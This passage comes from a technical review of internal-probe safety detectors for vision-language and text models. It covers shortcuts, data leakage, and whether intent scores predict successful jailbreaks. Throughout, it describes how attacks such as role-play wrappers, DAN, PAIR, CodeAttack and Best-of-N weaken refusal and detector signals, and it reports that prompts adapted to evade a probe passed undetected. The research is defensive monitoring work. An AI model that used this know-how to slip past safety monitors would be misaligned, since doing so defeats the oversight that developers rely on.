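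A probe can also do well on held-out data while relying on a text shortcut. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3.5-9B to distinguish harmless inputs, openly toxic ones, and ones whose toxicity depends on the image and text together. The probe was 88.2% accurate on held-out groups of inputs. For the last category, it gave the correct class an average probability of 0.812 with the image and 0.824 when the researchers removed it.

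### Crossing two scenes with two requests

A test that removes both shortcuts has to vary the image and the request together. Zhang and colleagues built one from 300 MSSBench cases. Each case has a safe scene, a hazardous scene, and two requests to do something that is dangerous only in the hazardous scene. They added requests to describe the picture, which gave 600 groups of four inputs, each with exactly one unsafe input.

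The table shows one group, with the best scores a detector could assign from the request alone or the image alone. The last column gives the sum of the two scores.

| Scene | Request | Label | Score from request | Score from image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Describe | Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | Act | Harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hazardous | Describe | Harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous | Act | Risky | 1 | 1 | 2 |

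A detector that uses only the request gives the same score to both inputs that share a request. At best, it scores requests to act above requests for a description, so the risky input ties for first place with a harmless one. Breaking the tie at random puts the risky input first half the time. A detector that uses only the image has the same problem with the two inputs that share the hazardous scene. Neither detector can rank the risky input first in more than 50% of groups, however well it recognises intentions or hazards.

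AUROC is less strict here. A detector that ignores the image or the request could still have an AUROC of 0.83. The risky input would tie with one of the three harmless inputs in its group, which counts as half, and score higher than the other two, giving (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6.

The results below are the share of groups in which each probe ranked the risky input first. The training and test groups shared no images. For the "joined" probe, the researchers ran the model once with only the image and once with only the request, then joined the two hidden states end to end into one list of numbers.

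| Information given to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and request, processed separately and joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and request, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The probes with access to both the scene and the request did far better than the limit of 0.5, so the hidden state at the final prompt token contains information about both. This is much better evidence than a high score on any of the five public benchmarks.

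These results come from the second of four probed depths (layer 11 in Qwen3-VL and layer 7 in SmolVLM2). At the last probed layer, the joint result fell to 0.831 in Qwen3-VL and 0.556 in SmolVLM2, below the results of joining separate states there (0.859 and 0.803). A developer who probed only the last layer of SmolVLM2 might wrongly conclude that the model never combined the image with the request.

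The detector seems to have more trouble with the image than with the request. The joint probe on Qwen3-VL perfectly separated inputs that had the same image and different requests (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was 0.958 for inputs that had the same request and different scenes. Park, Seo and colleagues found a similar weakness with pictures of typed text. They kept the request the same and changed only the text in the picture, for example from harmful instructions to steps for making pizza dough. The final token's hidden states separated the two kinds of input only weakly, which they attribute to the model attending too little to the text in the image.

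The control may still contain subtler shortcuts. The descriptions come from a fixed list of eight sentences, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the probes on new ones. A probe could have learned to recognise those eight sentences without learning the difference between describing and acting. The scenes come from MSSBench, so the probe could also have learned to tell web pictures from COCO photographs. These two cues together would be enough to rank the risky input first in every group. Using new descriptions and taking all the images from a single source would rule this out.

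### Adding two signals is enough

The joined probe did nearly as well as the joint one on Qwen3-VL, although the model never processed the image and the request together. This is because a probe can pick out the risky input by adding one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act. The risky input then gets 2 and every other input gets at most 1, as the last column of the table above shows. A linear probe on joined states can do this because its score is a weighted sum of the image's numbers plus a weighted sum of the request's.

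Processing the image and the request together added 2.8 percentage points on Qwen3-VL, which is within the statistical uncertainty, and 7.1 on SmolVLM2. The joint probe therefore shows that both kinds of information are available in one place, but the model may have stored them side by side without combining them.

For a detector, addition may be good enough. It fails when the same request is safer in one scene and a different request is safer in the other. Suppose a picture shows the traffic light for cars, and the user asks either "Can I drive on?" or "Can I walk across?" Driving is dangerous when the light is red, and walking is dangerous when it is green. Let *a* be the score from the image and *b* the score from the request. The two dangerous inputs have a total score of

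*a*(red) + *b*(drive) + *a*(green) + *b*(walk)

The two safe inputs have the same total as the two dangerous ones, because the same terms are added in a different order. The dangerous inputs therefore cannot both score higher than the safe ones, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. A linear probe could pass this test only if the model had already computed something about the particular combination. Groups like this would be a useful addition to the control, which has only one dangerous combination per group.

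Park, Lee and colleagues try to isolate what addition leaves out. They run the model on the full input, the image alone and the text alone, and then calculate

*r* = *h*(both) − *h*(image) − *h*(text) + *μ*

where *μ* is the average hidden state for harmless inputs. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 1 for harmless inputs and rises to 2 with either the image alone or the text alone. If the two effects simply add, the number is 3 for the full input and *r* is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If it is 5 instead, *r* is 2, and the extra must come from the combination.

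The results differed greatly between the two models. In LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built to classify unsafe content, a probe on *r* was 98.4% accurate on held-out groups, compared with 33.4% for a probe on the ordinary hidden states. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probe on *r* was 64.2% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the probe on the ordinary hidden states. Removing the image did not lower the *r* probe's average probability for jointly toxic inputs, so the useful signal in Qwen3.5 seems to come mostly from the text. The models have different purposes and training, so the comparison does not show why the results differed.

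Changing a model's computation gives more direct evidence than reading its results. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked attention between chosen parts of the input and measured how much of the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts remained. At least 92% remained when they stopped the final token from attending to the image, but only 24% to 56% remained when they stopped the text after the image from attending to it. This supports what their copying experiments suggested, that information about the hazard reaches the final token through the text, which includes the request. They again tested this only on explicit questions about safety.

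This step can also fail. When a model recognised the hazard but still judged the image safe, the hidden states of the text after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as they did in correctly judged cases. When the researchers asked the same models a factual question about the hazard, the figure was 75% to 85%. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports a similar failure with images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. Models reliably identified the content of each but often failed to connect them. In such cases, a detector that reads the final token may miss the risk too, even though the hidden states at the image positions clearly represent the hazard.

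### Testing on photographs from the training set

Benchmarks that reuse photographs can also leak information from the training data into the test data. Even if a developer puts each request entirely in one set or the other, the same photograph can appear with one request in training and another in testing. If the photograph always has the same label, a probe can classify the test input correctly just by memorising the photograph.

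Zhang and colleagues compared this split with one that also keeps each photograph in only one part of the data. They used the same kind of image-token probe as in their cascades, again with a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Benchmark and model | Recall when images can be shared | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| MSSBench, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 88.9% | 40.3% |
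| VSCBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 41.3% |
| VSCBench, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 34.4% | 34.9% |

In MSSBench, 58.5% of the records shared an image across the split, compared with 2.0% in VSCBench, where recall changed much less. Because of this leak, a lookup table from file size in bytes to label recovered every MSSBench test label.

The same mistake can make a probe look much worse than it is. In the MOSSBench pairs, each photograph has one harmless and one harmful request. If one request is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the photograph predicts the wrong label. Image-based probes on Qwen3-VL had an AUROC of only 0.11 to 0.29 with this split, and exactly 0.5 when both requests in each pair stayed in the same set.

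The probes in this comparison could not use the request, so their recall on new images measures only how well they recognise unsafe scenes. Zhang and colleagues do not report recall at a strict threshold for the joint probe from the four-way control. That probe scored 0.958 on the control, which means it usually ranks the risky input first among four closely matched ones. The score does not show how many dangerous requests the probe would catch in real traffic.

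### Moving to another benchmark

When the researchers trained the image-token probes on MSSBench and tested them on VSCBench, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. The thresholds also failed to transfer in one direction. MSSBench probes set to flag 5% of harmless inputs flagged 55% to 80% of the harmless inputs in VSCBench.

Moving the threshold fixed the false alarms, but the probes still ranked inputs poorly. Even with the best threshold for the new benchmark, average recall was between 6.9% and 14.8%, compared with 29.9% to 41.3% for probes trained and tested on different images from the same benchmark. The cause is unclear. Each probe may have learned the style of its benchmark's images, or the two benchmarks may contain different kinds of hazard. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* also found that detectors trained on labels improved greatly on their own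 data but transferred poorly to other data.

Other detectors might do better. Zhang and colleagues tested linear probes on two fairly small models and did not apply the same controls to HiddenDetect, Learning to Detect or any purpose-built safety model. The published evaluations of HiddenDetect and Learning to Detect include neither same-image pairs nor groups that combine every scene with every request. Both detectors target jailbreaks, which can often be clearly recognized from the image or the text alone, so their good results are weak evidence that they can detect joint risk.

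### From ranking scenes to warning users

A model can rank two scenes correctly and still misclassify one of them. Barrios and Barrios asked their 14 open models whether each input was safe and computed a risk score from the probabilities of the two answers. On MSSBench, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of matched pairs. Across all pairings of a safe scene with an unsafe one, the figure was 85.9% (the AUROC). The best single threshold on this score classified 79.0% of scenes correctly, while the model's own answers were right for only 69.8%. Accuracy on matched pairs therefore overstates how well a detector performs when it must judge one input at a time.

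One difficulty is that the request can shift the score regardless of how dangerous the input is. VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe images for each request. Barrios and Barrios set a separate threshold for each request, equal to the average score of its six images. Accuracy averaged over the models was 77.2%, compared with 70.3% when they set thresholds the same way for random groups of images from different requests. A service could not easily use this method, because it would need a suitable mix of safe and unsafe images for every new request. But the result shows that a score can depend on both the image and the request without combining them correctly.

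Zhang and colleagues did not measure how their models would answer a user. Barrios and Barrios tested this for two of their models on 150 pairs from MSSBench, using the original requests with no mention of safety. Qwen3.5-2B warned of a risk in 55.3% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45.3% of those about safe ones. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, the rates were 24.7% and 26.0%. When asked directly about safety, both models had ranked at least 92% of the same pairs correctly. In one pair, a user wants camera settings for photographing moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Both models gave the scene on the track a higher risk score, but answered with shutter speeds and did not mention the track.

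## Does a high risk score predict that the model will produce harm?

As the rail-yard example shows, a risk score can be right about an input and still be a poor guide to the answer.

A risk score might measure harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for something harmful. It might measure the presence of an attack, such as a story or an image designed to get around refusal training. Or it might predict whether a particular model will give a harmful answer. If someone puts a request for weapon instructions inside a story and the model refuses, the input contains both harmful intent and an attack, but the model's answer is not harmful.

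Developers mostly train and test detectors on intent or attacks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector for text models and treats whether a jailbreak works as out of scope. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) describes a probe trained on the type of robot instruction, not on what a robot did. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the published tests of HiddenDetect and contrastive scoring also mainly measure how well these methods separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

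The intent of a request does not by itself determine how the model responds. In the blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues, MiMo-VL-7B-RL refused 93.9% of harmful requests without an image, but only 69.6% when a blank image followed the request. Because of causal masking, a probe that reads only the words before the image would give each request the same score with or without the image, even though the model refused fewer requests with it. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals but did not check how harmful the other answers were.

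### Matched requests with real answers

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (August 2026), by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, tested whether a score trained on the intent of requests predicts harmful answers in text-only models. The researchers took 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and wrote each one both plainly and inside a wrapper. The five wrappers included a role-play, a false claim of authority and a research pretext. Harmless and harmful requests got the same wrappers, so a wrapper did not reveal the intent. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the requests, and a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

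The main risk score comes from attention instead of hidden states. The researchers insert three learned vectors into the system prompt and measure the attention from the final input position to these vectors in 20 attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention within a layer). A set of decision trees, trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, turns these measurements into a score. The vectors stay in the same place whatever the user writes, so a wrapper cannot change where attention is measured. The model wrote its answers without these vectors in the prompt.

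| Measurement on Llama | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping the harmful requests made them more dangerous but lowered their risk scores. The last row shows, surprisingly, that the failed attack had the higher score in about 78% of the 1,971 possible pairings of the 27 successful and 73 failed attacks. The result for plain requests is in the same direction but is based on only five successes.

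A score can detect harmful intent well and still rank failed attacks above successful ones. Suppose two harmless requests score 0.1 and 0.2, two successful attacks score 0.4 and 0.5, and two failed attacks score 0.8 and 0.9. The score separates attacks from harmless requests perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but it ranks every successful attack below every failed one (AUROC 0.0).

One possible reason is that the model refuses when it detects harm, and the score measures much the same thing. An attack that hides the harm from the model would then hide it from the detector too. The researchers' explanation is slightly different. They suggest that a wrapper may weaken the signs of harm and separately make the model more compliant. Their data can't show which explanation is correct.

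The reversal on Llama held up in several checks. The more effective wrappers also lower the score more, which could produce a reversal by itself. Adjusting for the wrapper raised the AUROC to 0.333, still below chance. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, and the AUROC stayed at 0.220. When the researchers sampled five new answers to each request, the AUROC was between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they defined success. Four other internal signals, including one modelled on HiddenDetect, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248.

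The evidence from other models and attacks is more mixed. With a score built from its own attention, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.078, but only ten attacks on it succeeded. Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.470, close to chance. It had already answered 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests, so wrapping could change little. The researchers also tried seven stronger attacks on Llama with two judges. Of the 14 AUROCs, six were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it.

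No person checked the outcome labels, and the judges often disagreed. PAIR, an attack that uses another AI model to reword a request until it works, had a success rate of 52% when judged by Llama Guard and 7% when judged by Qwen3. It is fairly safe to conclude that a good intent score need not predict whether an attack succeeds, but it is much less certain how often the ranking reverses.

### What a filter spends its flags on

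The researchers then used the score to filter the 100 wrapped harmful requests. They set the threshold using separate harmless requests, aiming for false positive rates of 5% and 10%. An attack counts as successful if it gets a harmful answer when no filter is present.

| | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests actually flagged | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed attacks blocked | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) |
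| Successful attacks blocked | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |
| Successful attacks let through | 23 | 19 |
| Success rate among attacks let through | 35% | 58% |

At the 5% setting, 31 of the 35 attacks the filter blocked would have failed anyway. The other four would have succeeded, whereas random blocking with the same false positive rate would stop only one or two successful attacks. The filter reduces the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23 and then to 19. The success rate among unblocked attacks, shown in the last row, still rises above the 27% seen without a filter because the filter removes so many attacks that would have failed.

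The rising rate matters if a later stage treats a low score as evidence of safety. Under the confirm rule, for example, most of the successful attacks in this test would not reach the second check.

At the 5% setting, the researchers attribute 24% of the leak to the reversed ranking, 23% to the general drop in scores that wrapping causes, and 53% to requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper. At the 10% setting, they attribute 53% to the reversed ranking.

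### Training on outcomes instead

The same attention measurements can help predict whether an attack will succeed. The researchers used them to train a new classifier on whether each attack had worked. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped requests it had not seen in training, and 0.875 when the type of wrapper was also new. If it blocked 35 of the 100 wrapped requests, as the 5% filter did, about four successful attacks would get through instead of 23.

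The classifier did less well on WildJailbreak, a dataset of more varied adversarial prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 when trained and tested on different prompts from that dataset, compared with 0.651 for a model that used only word frequencies. The result on wrapped requests also depends on the judge: with Qwen3's labels, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and it was no longer clear that the classifier had learned more than which wrappers tend to work. Both tests contained only harmful requests, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the classifier would flag.

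Developers who use outcome labels also have to generate and judge new answers whenever they change the model. The same 100 wrapped requests produced 27 harmful answers from Llama, 70 from Mistral and 10 from Qwen. Probes trained on these labels may fail on new attacks too. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* cites earlier work on the same Llama model in which probes trained to predict attack success could do worse than chance on other families of attack.

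Wei and colleagues found that hidden states in vision-language models also carry information about whether the model will refuse a harmful request. They paired openly harmful requests with images and sorted them by whether the model refused. In the middle and deep layers of three older models, including LLaVA-1.5, linear probes at the last input token separated harmless inputs, refused requests and successful attacks almost perfectly. However, some kinds of image succeed more often than others, so the probes may partly have recognised the kind of image.

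### Does the harm signal survive a successful attack?

Two 2026 studies of text models conclude that much of a model's internal signal of harm survives successful attacks, although lower risk scores for these attacks could suggest that they work by erasing it.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) started with about 10,000 attacks and kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They then measured how much each attention head contributes to the model's refusal signal. Under attack, some heads, mostly in the first four layers, became much less active, while others, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active.

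Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads made Llama-3 comply with 95.0% of harmful requests that it normally refuses, compared with 4.0% for suppressing 21 random heads. An attack therefore needs to disable only a small part of the model to get past refusal, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

The signal persists in successful attacks but is weaker. In Llama-2's middle layers, the heads' average activity strength fell from 0.397 for refused requests to 0.222 for successful attacks. Much of the robust heads' activity was a response to the attack template itself, so it may partly indicate an attack rather than a harmful request.

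In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on every layer to distinguish prompts with sexual content from descriptions of home scenes. The labels therefore record the type of prompt, not how the model responded. Wrappers such as a fictional framing reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%, which the researchers call a gap between recognition and enforcement. The 6% figure does not show whether the prompts that succeeded scored lower than those the model refused. The researchers also don't claim that the model uses the features these probes detect to determine its response.

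These findings are compatible with a reversed ranking. Yin and colleagues compared successful attacks with harmless requests and with plain requests that the model refused, but the reversal appears in the comparison with failed attacks, which they did not make. In the invented example, successful attacks score 0.4 and 0.5, well above the harmless requests and well below the failed attacks, so the signal has weakened but not disappeared.

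For some attacks, however, the signal seems to disappear from the prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at a formatting token after it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) traces this distinction to work from 2025. Each measurement uses a direction found by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The table shows average results for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

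| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (the AI plays an unrestricted persona) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (reworded request) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A detector that reads only the last token of the request would probably miss many PAIR attacks, and one that reads only the formatting token would miss many DAN attacks. CodeAttack could get past both. With all three attacks, some recognition of harm appears once the model starts to write, so the answer is worth scoring too, as PGuard does.

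Signals measured while a model writes its answer help predict whether it will produce harm, but not reliably. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), one such signal in text models leaned towards compliance in 92.3% of 285 successful jailbreaks, but also in 49.7% of 435 failed ones. If a system stopped every answer with a signal leaning that way, only about 55% of the attacks it stopped would have succeeded.

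Researchers similarly disagree about whether an image prevents a vision-language model from recognising harm. Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse, and they cite as partial evidence the warnings in many of the harmful answers. The evidence that images prevent recognition comes mainly from requests such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", in which only the image shows what the activity is. Wei and colleagues mostly studied requests that state the harm in words. Both views could be right for the inputs studied, since a model may overlook in a picture what it would notice in a sentence. The warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the *HARC* results suggest that a model may not recognise harm until it has begun to answer.

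### A robot guard trained on what happened

In some multimodal systems, nobody intends harm, so intent labels don't help. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. The instructions were ordinary, such as putting a pot on a stove. The researchers placed a risky object in a simulated scene and moved it until the robot did something unsafe, such as picking up a knife or putting a book on a lit stove.

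They used these runs to train a detector called SimpleVLA-Guard for the robot model π0. The training and test data contain 400 unsafe runs and 400 safe ones. Half of the safe runs include a risky object, but the robot finishes its task without an accident. A detector that responded only to risky objects could not distinguish these safe runs from the unsafe ones, so at a false positive rate of 10% it would catch only about 20% of unsafe runs.

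At each step, the guard reads 1,024 numbers from the part of π0 that generates movements. A small network with a memory combines them with earlier steps into a risk score, and the system stops the robot if the score passes a threshold. The threshold changes during a run because scores tend to rise near the end even when the robot is safe.

| | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs caught at 10% false positives | 73.4% | 69.1% |
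| Unsafe runs without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe runs with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Drop in success on harmless tasks (percentage points) | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The guard detects more than the presence of a knife, and it often stops the robot in time. But it may be partly detecting that a task is going wrong, rather than that it is dangerous. All the safe runs in the data succeed, whereas about 38% of unsafe runs in the wider experiments with π0 did not complete the task. Adding safe runs that fail harmlessly would help distinguish the two explanations.

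The guard also scores the robot while it acts, so its results do not show that a detector could predict an accident from the first image and instruction, before the robot moves. Training gives the early steps of unsafe runs little weight so that the guard learns from evidence that builds up over time.

### When blocking failed attacks is still worthwhile

One argument for detecting intent is that a harmful request is worth blocking even if the model would have refused it. The filter on Llama reduced the number of harmful answers without needing outcome labels. The intent behind a request also stays the same when a developer replaces the model, although the detector needs retraining.

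The reply is strongest when attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. The Best-of-N attack works roughly this way, by generating many variations of a request. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Best-of-N raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama from 10% to 94% when measured with Llama Guard, and from 4% to 26% when measured with Qwen3.

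Blocking one failed attempt does little to stop an attacker, who can send another variation. Flags become more useful when the service counts them for each account. If a filter catches 42.5% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts will trigger at least one flag 99.6% of the time. False alarms also accumulate, so the service would have to wait for several flags before acting. An attacker who succeeds early or spreads attempts over many accounts could still get through.

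The reply is much weaker when each flag uses a scarce resource, such as a human reviewer's time or a slow second check. If the model already refuses most of the flagged requests, a service would prevent more harm by prioritizing the attacks likely to succeed. It could use an intent score to look for repeated attempts and an outcome score to decide which inputs to check first, provided it tests both scores on answers from the model it deploys.

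The reply also does not apply to a user who asks how to serve spoiled food or photograph trains from the track. These users intend no harm, so even a perfect detector of harmful intent could let their requests through.

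## What would show that a detector tracks one particular failure?

A developer might train a detector on cases where a model refuses harmful content as text but helps with it as an image, and then say that the detector identifies cases where an image stopped the model from refusing. This claim is more specific than saying that the detector catches harmful inputs, and it affects how flagged inputs should be routed. Rerunning the input as text only may restore refusal if the image weakened it, but does little if the model would have answered the text anyway.

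### Three conditions

A detector tracks a particular failure *F* if three things are true:

1. Its score rises when *F* occurs.
2. Its score stays low when *F* does not occur, even on inputs that closely resemble the failures.
3. Its score rises because of *F*, not because of something that accompanies it.

A developer can test the first two by recording the model's answers and comparing them with the scores. The third is harder to test. Suppose a test contains 50 pictures of typed instructions and 50 harmful photographs, and the model follows all the instructions but refuses to help with any of the photographs. A detector that only recognises typed text would then predict failure with an AUROC of 1.0.

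A detector that runs at the end of prefill produces its score before the model has written anything, so the harmful answer cannot cause the score. In the third condition, "because of *F*" therefore has to mean that the score responds to the internal state that leads to the failure. If that state changed and the rest of the input stayed the same, the score should change too.

A detector might also get a high score because it responds to the topic (any mention of weapons), the wording (commands instead of questions), the length of the template around a request, the dataset an input came from, or the presence of an image. The control that crosses two scenes with two requests rules out detectors that use only the image or only the request, but it does not rule out all of these explanations.

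### Comparing harmless inputs with each other

One simple test is whether a detector separates two harmless collections of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained two linear probes on the text model Vicuna-7B, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer, and included this test when they checked what each probe separates.

| Measurement | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
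|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts flagged | 89% | 21% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, calibration collection | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, benchmark | 26% | 7% |

The early-layer probe separates the two harmless collections better than it separates harmful from harmless inputs, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe is much better at detecting harm, but it also separates the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792, so it responds to something besides harm. Topic may be part of the explanation, because the probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which are counterparts of its harmful ones.

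A good harm detector could also score one harmless collection higher if its requests are closer to being dangerous. The test is therefore most informative when both collections are clearly harmless.

The middle-layer probe flagged 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts adapted to evade it. On another model, Llama-2, a probe of the same kind blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the attack results were almost the same with and without the probe (a correlation of 0.965). A developer can discover this only by running the same prompts without the probe.

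For images, the test would pair the same questions with two collections of harmless pictures, such as everyday photographs and product pictures from shopping sites. If the detector separates the two collections well, it is responding to the source or style of the pictures. The test is easy to run because it needs no dangerous material and nobody has to judge the answers.

### Replacing only the harmful part

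Another test is to keep the form of a harmful input but make its content harmless. *False Sense of Security* (2025) did this with text prompts. In one set of tests, probes identified 99% to 100% of the malicious prompts in four benchmarks, but they also flagged 63% to 82% of the harmless versions. The study attributes these false positives to the phrasing of instructions and to "trigger words" that are common in malicious prompts.

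*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes several related tests for text models. Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, but the tests are still useful. They were designed for a probe that reads the first few words of an answer, and most could be adapted to images.

| Test on text | Rival explanation | Possible version for images |
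|---|---|---|
| Keep the template and make the request harmless | The template | Keep the font and layout of a typed picture and replace the instructions with a recipe |
| Compare the words in flagged and unflagged inputs | Trigger words | Compare colours, file sizes and amounts of typed text |
| Vary the length of the template | Length | Vary the resolution, which changes the number of image tokens |
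| Test on new templates, in both familiar and new styles | Memorised templates | Test on new fonts, layouts and image sources |

If replacing the harmful part of an input barely changes the detector's score, the detector was responding to the rest of the input. Mitra therefore recommends putting harmless requests into every attack template and reporting how many the detector flags. If the detector flags every harmless request in a template, then catching every attack in that template is very little evidence that it detects the harmful part.

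Changing the resolution could also change whether the model can read the picture, so the developer has to record the answers again. This is less of a problem with blank images. Zhang and colleagues compared blank-image sizes in 12 model settings that allowed an image smaller than the standard one. In 11 of them, the smallest image had at least 77% of the standard image's effect on refusal. A developer can therefore often change the number of image tokens several-fold with little effect on refusal. If the detector's score still changes greatly, it is probably responding to length.

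### Following the score through the input

A detector may also miss a failure because it reads the wrong position. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes at the final prompt token of three text models, using only plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
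|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless near-miss requests | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Because the requests are the same, the templates must account for the drop. Doda also found that the probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar data alone does not explain the drop. Making the probes 16 times as wide helped slightly on two models and made detection worse on OLMo3, so small probe size alone does not explain it either.

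The probes seem to have learned a shortcut. Each one reads only 64 directions in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would have about 1.6% of its squared length in the part that the probe reads. That part contained 9.0% to 12.6% of the squared length of the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The probes therefore respond to resemblance to plain harmful prompts and pick up little of what distinguishes the jailbreaks they miss from harmless prompts.

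Doda next scored every position in the missed jailbreaks. In every case where software could locate the original request (87 on Llama, 65 on Mistral and 127 on OLMo3), the score was high at the request and low at the final token. But a high score in the middle of a prompt is weak evidence that the model recognised harm and the template then hid it. When Doda used the highest score at any position, the probes flagged 100% of the jailbreaks and also 100% of the harmless near-miss requests.

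A method that uses the whole sequence of hidden states did better. It estimates whether the sequence is more typical of harmful or harmless prompts, and it caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks while flagging 6% to 15% of the near misses. However, all the test prompts in jailbreak templates were harmful, so these detections may partly reflect the templates rather than the harmful content. Testing the method on harmless requests in the same templates would show how much the templates matter.

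This kind of test would be especially clear if the image came after the request. Causal masking keeps the hidden states at the request tokens the same with or without the image, so any change in the final token's score must come from the image or the tokens after it. A developer could add the same image to harmful and harmless requests and compare how their scores change. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the detector is responding to the presence of an image. If only the harmful requests' scores fall, the image has weakened the signal of harm, and the developer could then check whether those scores fall most when the model stops refusing.

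### What an intervention adds

All these tests change the input and observe the score. An intervention changes the model's computation directly, which can show whether an internal signal affects behaviour or is only correlated with it.

The blank-image study shows why good prediction isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues found a direction in the hidden state at the last input token that separates text requests the model refuses from those it answers. They call a hidden state's position along this direction the refusal signal. Its AUROC was 0.93 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.94 on Kimi-VL. They then added a blank image to harmless requests and used the signal to predict how refusals would change.

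| Model | Actual change in refusals (percentage points) | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Clean" version | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Mixed" version | +15.2 | −0.2 |

On Kimi-VL, the signal predicts refusal of text requests very well but completely misses the increase in refusal that the image causes. A detector of image-related failures therefore has to be tested on changes that an image causes, even if it works well on text.

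Zhang and colleagues also kept the image tokens in the input but blocked every later position from attending to them. On MiMo-VL, the model refused 93.9% of harmful requests without an image, 67.9% with a blank image and 96.0% with attention to the image blocked. The image therefore lowers refusal through the later positions that attend to it, and the extra input length alone does not explain the drop. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they subtracted the image's average effect from the last token's hidden state at one layer. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 81 to 64 out of 100. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 79 refusals, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

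A developer could use either intervention to test a detector. If blocking the image restores refusal and lowers the detector's score, that is evidence that the score tracks the loss of refusal. If refusal returns but the score stays high, the detector is responding to something else.

The developer should intervene at an earlier layer and let the model compute the hidden state that the probe reads, rather than edit that state directly. If the probe's score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, subtracting a vector *v* from *h* changes the score by −*w*·*v*, whether or not refusal changes.

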